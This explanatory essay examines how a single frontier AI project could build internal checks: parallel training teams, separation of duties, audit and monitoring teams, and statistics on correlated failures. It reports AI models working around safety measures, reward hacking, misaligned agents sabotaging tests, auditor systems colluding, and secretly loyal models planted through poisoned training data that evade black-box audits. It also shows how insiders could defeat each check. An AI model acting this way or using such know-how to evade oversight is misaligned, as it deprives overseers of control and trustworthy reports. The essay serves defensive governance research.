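# Checks and balances inside a single AI project

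## What does a single AI project lose by having no rivals?

Checks and balances inside an AI project are arrangements that let some of its people, teams or AI systems find and stop the mistakes and misconduct of others. They matter most when one organisation under one leadership develops the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, and has no comparable competitor. This single project could be a company that has overtaken or bought its rivals, or a government programme that has absorbed them. Several companies now develop frontier AI, and each can catch some of the others' mistakes. A single project would have to replace these outside checks with internal ones, for instance by having teams train systems separately or by putting auditors and monitors outside the trainers' control.

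Suppose one project trains the most capable model in existence and announces that the model is safe. To check this claim, an outsider would need access to the model and its training records, and would need to know where to look for problems. If the project has no rival at the same level, nearly everyone with that knowledge works for the project.

The nearest real case is only a partial match. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, decided not to offer its new model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Most other people had to rely on the system card, the document in which the company reports its own tests. But other companies were training similar models, and their staff could at least judge whether the reported results were plausible. If there were only one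 project, there would be no rival staff to make that judgment.

### How developers make and check a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of building an AI system. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (the weights) whenever it makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled role. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward some outputs and penalise others, and alternate this training with tests until the results meet their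 specification. They add filters and tools, often use the system internally, and may then release it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few organisations try.

Faults can enter at every stage. Web-scale datasets are hard to curate, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, so developers do not know everything their base models have learned. A badly chosen reward in post-training can teach a model to look successful instead of succeeding. Internal use is the stage outsiders see least, and an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor there. This use is now extensive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work inside the company at any one time in August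 2026.

Developers check models mainly through alignment audits and monitoring. In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended objectives. They question the model, put it in staged situations and, if they have the access, examine its internal workings and training data. A monitor reviews what a system does while it is in use. The monitor can be a person, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically set one frontier AI agent to read another's actions and written reasoning. The Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what a monitor should catch: plain mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies nobody approved.

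Automated behavioural audits and monitoring of internal use can reveal different things about the same model. Anthropic used both to check Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had trained itself. In the audit, the model scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than the earlier Mythos 5. Through monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety measures.

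### Four parts of independence

Two parties are independent to the extent that one's errors, motives and orders are unconnected to the other's. Having several developers provides four kinds of independence, and a single project might keep one of them and lose the other three.

Developers who work separately make partly different errors. Suppose one company's automatic grader in post-training gives the same score to a working program and one that merely prints the expected answer, so its model learns to print the answer. A rival with a better grader gets a model without this habit, and customers who give both models the same job see the difference. If the world had only one grader and one model, people could easily mistake the behaviour for a limit of the technology.

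*Outside scrutiny* needs people with the skill to find a fault and a motive to publish it, and few people have both. Academics often have the motive but lack the computing power or the access. A project's own engineers have the skill and the access, but less reason to publish faults because their salaries depend on the project. A rival's engineers have the skill and a commercial reason to use it. Rivals also make some academic work possible. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators in particular, a bias that is much easier to establish by comparing systems from different makers.

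A single project also loses *separate command*. When several companies build advanced AI, nobody can give orders to all of them. A chief executive who tells their safety team to skip a test has no authority over another company's safety team. If that executive wanted every advanced model in the country to favour one politician, other companies' leaders would have to agree or fail to notice.

Finally, having several developers provides *alternative systems*. A hospital or an army that loses trust in one model can switch to another, or use one developer's model to monitor another's. The alternative doesn't have to be quite as good. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. How useful a system several months behind would be as a monitor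 depends on how fast the leader is improving. If a single project had a long lead, every alternative could be too weak to follow what its models do.

### The case against centralisation

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They argue that a merger would weaken scrutiny, because fewer actors would have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. It would also end the competition that gives companies reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and show that their models serve the public and not just the developer. In their view, having fewer projects would also tie each one more closely to the government, which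 has limited attention and, in the United States, only one president. Eventually the project and the government would hardly be separate centres of power. A project without competitors would also have no need to sell its best systems to keep its customers, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar made this more specific in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They give most weight to secret loyalties, where an AI system is disposed to advance a particular person's or group's interests and conceals it. A lone project would know far more than anyone else about how to plant and detect such loyalties, so outsiders could hardly verify that its systems had none. Several projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor each other in high-stakes settings, but this isn't possible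 when one project has a large lead. Fewer developers would have frontier capabilities of their own, and the remaining one would have less reason to share. The government and the army would depend on a single supplier, so one secret loyalty or security flaw would affect every system they had deployed, including weapons.

These arguments rest on incentives and structure, since nobody has yet observed a merged frontier project. They are persuasive about scrutiny, command and alternatives. They are much weaker on the benefit of rivals making different errors, where the shared security flaw is almost the only example, because they mainly concern the abuse of power rather than honest mistakes. In its 2024 note, Forethought called it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, though its best guess was net bad because of concentrated power. Forethought accepted that a single project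 could have internal checks, but thought these would be easier to abandon than competition is.

### What rivals cost

A company with rivals has reason to cut testing short if it fears losing its lead, and it may be overtaken if it pauses at a dangerous moment. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would probably reduce this pressure to rush among Western developers, though teams inside one project can race too, and regulation might slow several companies without merging them. A merger is much less certain to calm a race with China. Pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, or China could respond by centralising and speeding up as well.

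A single project also has both advantages and disadvantages for security. It has fewer separate systems to defend and could use a government's best protection for its model weights, which a thief could copy and run. But it would also be a more tempting target, so it would probably face earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

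A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours at least a temporary monopoly. Its author thinks a monopoly would leave more room to slow down as AI begins to accelerate its own development, when even a few months' pause could matter a great deal, and expects model weights to be easier to secure. Unlike in a national merger, a coalition of countries would govern the project so that no one country controls superintelligence. The author still lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitation.

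Rivals also add risk, because each additional project is another chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one project would do so would be 5 per cent with one project and about 18.5 per cent with four (1 − 0.95⁴). Whether rivals add this much risk depends on two assumptions: that a lone project would be as careful as each of the four, and that no rival could spot or contain another's dangerous system in time. Independent developers help when one can catch another's fault before it does harm, but they add risk when each can do irreparable harm alone. A single project with two internal teams could in principle compare their systems before releasing either.

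Today's developers are also not fully independent of one another. Most leading models share one basic network design, the transformer, and learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Some developers rent computing power from specialised providers that may also serve other developers. Researchers change employers and take their methods with them. Some developers use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this can spread capabilities even from closed models. Faults may spread the same way. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which behavioural traits passed from model to model through training data, even after the data was filtered.

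An attacker can use shared data to make several supposedly separate systems fail together. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during pre-training in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If several developers collect the same poisoned pages, having several developers is little protection. A divided project should therefore be compared with rivals that are only partly independent.

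### Honest error and deliberate subversion

A check may have to deal with an honest mistake or with an adversary. Nobody is trying to protect an honest mistake, so anyone who examines the work in a different way has some chance of finding it, even a colleague who answers to the same boss. The remedy for such mistakes is variety in data, methods and people.

Someone who subverts a model on purpose will study the checks and evade or tamper with them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter, while doing so little other damage that the filter could still pass adversarial testing. Variety between teams is a poor defence if one executive can order both to comply. A project needs divided authority and access controls that also bind senior people to guard against deliberate subversion.

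*AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, terrorists who poison public datasets, and insiders with a grievance or an ideology among the possible culprits. *AI-Enabled Coups* is most concerned with the project's own leaders, who have the widest access and also control the budgets and careers of the people meant to check them.

Secret loyalty is the clearest case of subversion. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model. A secret loyalty can be hard to tell from an accident. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was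 unintended and resulted from what the model knew about its own origin, but an observer who saw only the answers could not have told whether it was deliberate.

Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained such a loyalty into small open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. They encouraged such acts in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar ones that did not. Auditors who could only converse with the models, and did not know whom the loyalty served, never exposed it with any of five standard questioning techniques. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did identify poisoned examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. The models were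 small and the loyalty narrow, so these figures may not hold for frontier systems. Still, a checker inside the project might do better than a rival company at detecting such a loyalty, because the checker could read the training data while a rival would normally see only the finished model, provided that whoever planted the loyalty does not also choose what the checker may read.

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, starts as an honest error in training. Once it works inside the project, it may conceal the error and act like a hostile insider. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such an agent could sabotage tests and pass its misalignment on to its successors. By their account, AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

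## How can the work be divided inside one project?

A single project can divide its work in four main ways. It can have parallel teams train whole systems, or split the production of one system among several teams so that nobody controls all of it. It can set up an audit team outside the training teams. It can also have a separately trained model or separately managed staff monitor the model in use. These divisions replace different parts of the checks that rival projects provide, and a project could adopt several at once.

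### Parallel teams

Two parallel teams each have their own data selection, training code, post-training data and weights. Neither team may read or change the other's, and ideally they don't compare methods until both have finished. This separation is meant to lead the teams to make different errors and to give the project an alternative system. It does little to separate command, because both teams take orders from the same leadership.

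Two teams in one organisation will nearly always share something, and each shared input costs them some independence.

| Shared input | What the teams lose by sharing it |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Both models learn from the same gaps, falsehoods and poisoned pages. Separate filtering recovers part of the loss if the filters differ. |
| Base model | Both finished models can inherit the same pre-training faults, which a comparison between them won't reveal. |
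| Training code | One bug or one malicious change reaches both models. |
| Post-training data | Both models learn from the same flawed examples. |
| Evaluation tools | The models may differ, but both teams miss any fault the tools don't test for. |
| Compute cluster | One administrator or intruder can reach both sets of weights. |
| Staff | People carry assumptions from one team to the other, and a shared manager can give both the same order. |
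| AI research assistants | One assistant's blind spots, or its secret loyalty, can enter both teams' data, code and tests. |

Teams can share some resources without much weakening the checks between them. Two teams that collected the public internet separately would end up with mostly the same pages. Sharing a cluster greatly weakens protection against sabotage, but has much less effect on protection against honest mistakes. The project needs some common tests to compare two models, though each team could keep private ones as well.

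AI research assistants are the hardest case because sharing them can quietly undo the other separations. If the same model filters two teams' data and writes their code, the teams are less separate than they look. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no team or small group of executives have much more powerful AI research tools than everyone else, so that nobody can give an AI a loyalty the others can't detect. The easiest way to do this is to give every team the same best model, but that also makes the teams' errors more alike. Using two assistants of similar strength that were developed separately would avoid both problems. A project that had absorbed its rivals might already have two such assistants if it kept the rivals' models running.

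The main drawback of parallel teams is that each model gets less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 100 units of compute for its next model and would normally use 80 for pre-training and 20 for post-training. Two full runs would get 50 units each. If the teams share a base model and only post-train separately, the project pre-trains once and post-trains twice. It can then use about 67 units for the base model and 17 for each team's post-training, so each finished model is trained with about 83 units. In general, if post-training takes a fraction q of a normal run, each model gets 1/(1 + q) of the compute a single model would get. That is 83 per cent when q is 0.2 and 67 per cent when q is 0.5, so sharing saves less as post-training takes a larger share of the run.

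Halving the compute for a training run would give up a fairly small step in capability, judging roughly by how much AI companies let effective compute grow before calling for new safety tests. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for how the US government could run such a project more safely, lists these thresholds. At that time, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one. A project with a long lead could probably accept the loss in capability, while one racing a foreign rival might not be able to. An unequal split, where the second team trains a smaller model from scratch, would reduce the loss. This keeps the base models separate, but the smaller model may be too weak to replace the larger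 one.

Two post-training teams that share a base model probably guard better against subversion than against honest error. According to *AI Integrity*, someone who poisons pre-training data can't be sure that the poisoned data will survive filtering or affect the model as intended, and it is unclear whether this method could plant a sophisticated loyalty. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, and companies may underestimate the threat from insiders at that stage. Having two teams do post-training separately duplicates the stage where an insider can tamper most precisely. But if the base model has learned a common falsehood from the internet, both teams' models start with it.

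### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, a project builds a single model but divides the work among several teams. One team might collect and filter data, another run pre-training, another write the examples and rewards for post-training, and another deploy the finished weights. Each team controls its own stage and may not alter the others'. Banks apply the same principle when they forbid the clerk who enters a payment from approving it.

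This division partly substitutes for separate command, because an executive who wanted to plant a loyalty in the AI would need several people to cooperate or be careless. The division doesn't provide an alternative system, and it protects poorly against an honest mistake in the plan, because every team may correctly carry out the same bad specification.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI systems can do all of the work. Without such a rule, one executive could end up instructing the AI agents at every stage as they replaced each team's staff, even if no one had decided to end the division.

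Forethought also wants several people to review all code used to develop a model, which makes it harder for one programmer to secretly change what the model learns. This protection depends on reviewers having time to read the code, which is difficult when AI agents write most of it. It also depends on the reviewers not all using the same AI assistant.

Access controls limit who can change the data, code and weights. Forethought wants them to hold even against senior executives. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly recommends "zero-trust" rules for the training pipeline, under which nobody gets access because of their rank. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

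The last measure is a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the model. A program calculates this short string of characters from the complete file of weights, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. The project calculates the hash immediately after training, stores it in several safe places and regularly checks the model against it. A match means that nobody has altered the weights since the first calculation. It does not show that the training was clean, and someone who could edit every stored copy could replace the hash along with the model. Developers have a cruder safeguard against tampering during training. They routinely save snapshots of the model and record its error on test data, so a clumsy change to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance, though a careful change might not.

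Someone could also secretly add training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, distinguishes three levels of protection. At the lowest level, a company only audits the finished model, so an insider could deploy a different one. Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at this level. At the middle level, the company also prevents anyone from swapping the model or changing its prompt (its standing instructions). At the highest level, the company also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data.

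A complete record of the training data narrows the search for hidden behaviours. Auditors who have only the finished model must guess which of countless situations would trigger such a behaviour. But anyone who planted it must have used the training data, the training code or direct tampering with the weights. Code review and fingerprints help protect the code and weights, and the record covers the data. The project can use the record to filter out poisoned examples before training, or to investigate if the model later does something strange. If one person can add data without leaving a trace, however, the poisoned examples may be missing from the record.

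Davidson expects that audits and protection against swapping will eventually not be enough without the record. Even a complete record has limits, because data that looks harmless can sometimes pass on unwanted traits. Davidson therefore suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training, which an attacker might tailor to the model.

All of these measures slow people down. Technical staff constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further) for legitimate research, and any fine-tuning run could produce a model without safeguards. Forethought suggests allowing most of this work, but logging it, comparing it with the person's official duties, and requiring more sign-offs for runs that use a lot of compute. It also proposes a designated team that tries to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, to test whether the measures work together. Forethought expects projects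 under pressure to keep efficient measures longer, so making the measures convenient also improves security.

### An audit team outside the training teams

An audit team can read the models, data and code but cannot change them, and the training teams cannot choose what it reads. The audit team aims to provide the scrutiny that would otherwise come from a rival's engineers. According to Forethought, auditors need access to the model's internals, the training data, the code for the training algorithms, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs.

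Giving auditors access to the whole process conflicts with separation of duties, which is meant to prevent any one group from having that access. Read-only access reduces the danger, although a disloyal auditor could still leak what they learned. Davidson suggests that companies may have to keep some details of their audits secret from the people who build models, because an attacker who knows the tests can keep trying until a model passes them. This secrecy also means that honest trainers learn less from each audit and find it harder to contest a false alarm.

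Auditors who inspect two parallel teams can make those teams more alike. If they tell one team how the other solved a problem, both may use the same solution, along with any flaw hidden in it. To avoid this, auditors could tell a team about a fault in its work but withhold the other team's solution, at least until both models are complete.

Forethought would prefer auditors from outside the company. If a company refuses them full access, Forethought's second choice is for internal teams to audit with greater access and outsiders with less. Forethought considers a lone project's audits of itself unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might themselves have secret loyalties. An audit team therefore needs AI tools that the training teams didn't supply, and a project without parallel teams may not have any.

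Hastings-Woodhouse, who based the proposal partly on interviews with experts, would divide the checking between an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. The audit team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and looks for ways the project's alignment methods could fail. The risk team estimates how likely the project is to cause a catastrophe, but doesn't watch the model at work as a monitor does. It reports at each major checkpoint, such as before pre-training, post-training and internal use. For each possible disaster, such as loss of control, it gives the probability that moving to the next stage would cause it. It also forecasts several stages ahead.

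Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical teams must report dangerous capabilities to the project's leadership, the audit team and the risk team. To bury a report, a manager would have to keep it from all three. The people who decide whether to continue, including a governing board, don't write the risk estimates, because Hastings-Woodhouse fears that geopolitical pressure could distort the estimates if the same people did both jobs. These estimates are the weak part of the plan, since, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes.

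Hastings-Woodhouse took the case for separate risk estimates from an older dispute about toxic chemicals. Around 1980, industry groups and some members of Congress accused US regulators of adjusting their scientific findings to support decisions they had already made. One bill, H.R. 638, would have sent disputed scientific questions to a council of 15 full-time scientists, whose answers would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, a trade body, wanted a part-time advisory panel. According to the National Academies' 1983 review, critics replied that moving the scientists elsewhere wouldn't separate science from policy. When the data are insufficient, somebody still has to choose how cautious to be, for example in deciding whether liver tumours in mice are evidence of danger to people.

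The National Research Council committee behind that review took a middle position. It recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but no particular organisational arrangement. According to the National Academies text, the committee surveyed how agencies were organised and found "no clear evidence" that greater separation of staff reduced political influence. Separation also had drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options are under consideration and decision-makers need to hear directly how uncertain the evidence is. The committee preferred written assessments, common guidelines and review by independent scientists before an agency announced its plans, because agencies listen less to criticism afterwards. Ten years later, committee member D. Warner North repeated in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993)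 that the remedy was a better process, not a new institution.

Hastings-Woodhouse goes further than the committee by giving risk assessment its own team, with frequent meetings between teams to limit the loss of communication. This is a judgement about how high the stakes are, and the 1983 findings don't settle whether it is right. The regulators in that survey didn't manufacture the chemicals they assessed. In an AI project, the assessors and the builders work for the same employer, which probably makes separation more valuable. The committee's other remedies need few resources and would suit an AI project with or without a separate team. For example, an audit that begins after the leadership has announced a release date has the same problem as a scientific review that comes too late.

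### Monitoring by another model or other staff

One team can train a model while another monitors it, which keeps the model under scrutiny after an audit has ended. The monitoring team owns the monitor, sets the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm, and reads what it flags. This team may stop the model's actions but may not retrain the model. The training team may not train the monitor, write its instructions or switch it off. If the monitor has a different origin from the model, it also makes different errors from the model.

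A monitor built from the same base model as the model it watches is cheaper and may understand that model's work better, but it may also share its faults. According to Forethought's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether hidden flaws in a model survive the training that turns it into a safety classifier. If they do, whoever planted a flaw in the base model might have compromised the monitor too. The agenda advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being tested. A lone project can follow that advice only by using a parallel team's model, an older model from before the merger, or a weaker one from outside.

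Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* discusses AI checks and balances using a thought experiment from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some merely want to please and some want to steal the company, and the child can't tell which are which. Karnofsky suggests letting the applicants criticise one another, so that the child has to check only simple facts. Inside an AI project, developers would reward one system for answers that people rate highly, and an auditor system for showing convincingly that a highly rated answer is misleading.

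Karnofsky applies the same approach to security flaws. An AI system with hidden aims might find a flaw in the project's computers and save it for later. Developers could train several other systems solely to find and patch such flaws, and give each a good score only if it found something the others had missed. A system that hid the flaws it found would score badly, and it couldn't be confident that the others would hide them too.

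Karnofsky thinks using AI systems to audit one another could fail in two ways. The systems might coordinate against the people they work for, with auditors leaving out the most important problems. Or the argument between two systems might become too difficult for people to judge. To make coordination harder, Karnofsky suggests using systems that differ from one another, including some that are deliberately limited. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues more confidently that several imperfectly aligned systems can together suppress deception, even if none is trustworthy alone. A common objection is that untrustworthy systems can't make one another safe. Both sides mainly discuss systems far stronger than those of 2022, and much of their disagreement is about whether such systems would collude.

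People still have to receive the alarms, and they should have a different manager from the training teams. Otherwise a training manager under pressure to deliver could raise the monitor's alarm threshold.

### One model's path through the project

Suppose a project has two training teams, A and B, and an audit team, C. A and B share raw data and a compute cluster, but they pre-train separate base models with separate code and post-train them on separate data. Each training team uses AI assistants derived from its own earlier models. C can read everything but can't make changes. The project plans to release A's model and use B's to monitor it. At each stage, one person could still defeat this arrangement.

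1. A collection group gathers the raw data, and each team filters its own copy and enters the result in a tamper-proof log. The head of the collection group could add poisoned pages, or leave out a whole subject, before the copies go to A and B. If one administrator can edit the log, that person could also erase the evidence of later additions.

2. A and B pre-train their models on the shared cluster. An administrator with full rights could alter both runs. The project can reduce this risk by giving different administrators the rights to each run, though whoever appoints them might still choose two friends.

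3. An engineer on team A notices something alarming and wants to stop the run. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan any technical employee can ask for a halt, but one designated contact carries it out. The plan rotates this job among senior staff and keeps the contact away from the model, which might otherwise manipulate them. A contact who is absent, mistaken or disloyal could still block the halt. Two contacts would be safer if either could stop a run and only both together could restart it, at the price of more false alarms.

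4. Team A post-trains its model, and two people review each change to the code. A's team leader could choose reviewers who approve everything. If the leader also directs the AI agents that write and review the code, two signatures may amount to one person's opinion.

5. Team A hands the finished model to C. Whoever makes the handover could deliver a clean model and keep a tampered one for release. C therefore has to copy the weights directly from the cluster and calculate its own fingerprint.

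6. C examines the data and code, and gives both models the same tasks to see where they differ. The head of C could shelve a serious finding, and any member of C could tell team A which tests to expect. If auditors had to send their findings to the risk team at the same time as to their own head, no single person could shelve one.

7. Staff start to use A's model for research, with B's model as the monitor. The head of the monitoring team could exempt one user's work from review. An engineer with permission to fine-tune could turn the audited model into one that C has never seen, unless C also has to approve the new version.

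8. A deployment engineer loads the model onto the servers that customers use. C's fingerprint would expose different weights. It wouldn't expose a change to the prompt, with which one person could alter the model's behaviour and leave every weight in place. The project needs a fingerprint of the prompt as well, and someone other than the deployment engineer to check both.

The chief executive has no task at any of these stages but could still defeat the arrangement by replacing the heads of A, B and C, moving B's compute to A, or setting a release date that leaves C no time to finish.

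## How much does a second team add if both make similar mistakes?

A second training team takes people and computing power from the first, so its value depends on how many flaws it catches that the first would miss. If the teams make similar mistakes, both will miss more of the same flaws than they would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two teams that each miss 5 per cent of the dangerous flaws would both miss 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or one flaw in 400. A third such team would reduce that to one in 8,000.

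Multiplying the two teams' miss rates is correct only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that knowing whether one team missed a flaw doesn't help you guess whether the other did. In general, the chance that both miss a flaw is the chance that team A misses it times the chance that team B misses it *given that A did*. That second chance may be far above 5 per cent, even if the teams never speak to each other, because the flaws that A misses are probably the subtle ones.

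Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. Writing a program differs from training an AI model, but researchers have counted the mistakes that separate programming teams share.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

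The best-known count of shared mistakes is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the work with each other.

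Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values was wrong.

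Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

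Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent mathematically but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, even though they were 3,000 miles apart.

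Voting still helped a great deal. The average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failures by a factor of nearly 40.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of the method, and several former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One complaint was that students working casually produce poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, and that one participant with more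 than ten years of professional experience had made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

The critics also thought 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson pointed to a later study of eight versions, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suspected that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. They answered the complaint that a six-page specification left little room for variety by noting that UCLA's 64-page specification left less, because it dictated algorithms and variables.

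UCLA's evidence was that, of the 82 faults its programmers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson thought identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Similarly, two AI training teams could make very different mistakes and still produce models that misbehave in the same situations. A project that only compared the teams' lists of known bugs wouldn't notice.

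Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a repeat experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of those critics tested 20 programs from four universities and again had to reject the assumption that the programs fail independently. The objection about scale still applies, though less strongly, because all of these programs were short and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the problem they had used.

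### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separation isn't enough. Their argument uses d(x), the probability that a randomly chosen team fails on case x, which is close to 0 for an easy case and close to 1 for a very hard one.

1. Take a single case x. If two teams work separately, knowing how one did on x says nothing more about the other, and both fail with probability d(x) × d(x), or d(x)².
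2. The teams will face many cases. Averaging over them, and counting common cases more heavily than rare ones, the probability that both fail is E[d²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of d, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, is by definition Var(d) = E[d²] − E[d]². Therefore

P(both fail) = E[d]² + Var(d).

E[d] is one team's overall failure rate, so multiplying the two teams' rates gives E[d]². The actual chance that both teams fail on the same case is higher by the variance of d, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. That hardly ever happens in practice, so multiplication almost always understates the risk. This is true even when the project has kept the teams perfectly apart, because a case that one team fails on is more likely to be a hard one, which the other team is also more likely to fail on.

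A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 95 per cent of the flaws in a model are easy to find, and a team misses 1 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are hard, and the team misses 60 per cent of those. Its overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%. Now add a second team with the same miss rates on the same easy and hard flaws. If the two teams' misses were independent overall, both would miss the same flaw 0.16 per cent of the time (3.95% × 3.95%). Because both teams struggle with the same hard flaws, the figure is 0.95 × (1%)² + 0.05 × (60%)², or 1.8 per cent, more than ten times as much. About three quarters of the flaws that get past the first team are hard ones, so the second team misses 46 per cent of what the first has missed.

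Adding more teams of the same kind reduces missed flaws slowly. With three teams, 1.1 per cent of flaws would get past all of them. How the project combines the teams' verdicts matters as much as how many teams it has. Under a majority vote, as in N-version programming, two teams that miss a flaw overrule the one that sees it. A majority of three teams would miss 65 per cent of the hard flaws, compared with 60 per cent for a single team. Across all flaws, three voting teams would miss 3.3 per cent, barely better than one team alone. An AI project that wants safety from parallel teams should therefore let any one of them stop a release, though it will then have to deal with every team's false alarms.

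### Teams that work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, any team the project hires finds the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. Suppose the project makes team A and team B use different methods, so that each has its own difficulty function, dA and dB. For a given case both fail with probability dA(x) × dB(x). The average of a product of two quantities is the product of their averages plus their covariance, so

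P(both fail) = E[dA]E[dB] + Cov(dA, dB).

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent teams would. In the example, suppose that B also has trouble with 5 per cent of flaws, but not the same ones as A. Then 90 per cent of flaws are easy for both teams. For the other 10 per cent, one team has a 60 per cent chance of missing the flaw and the other has a 1 per cent chance. The joint miss rate falls to 0.07 per cent.

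| What the project has | Flaws that get past everyone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One team | 395 |
| Two teams with the same hard cases | 181 |
| Two teams that share half of their hard cases | 94 |
| Two teams with independent misses | 16 |
| Two teams with no hard cases in common | 7 |

It would take nine teams of the original kind to do better than the two in the last row.

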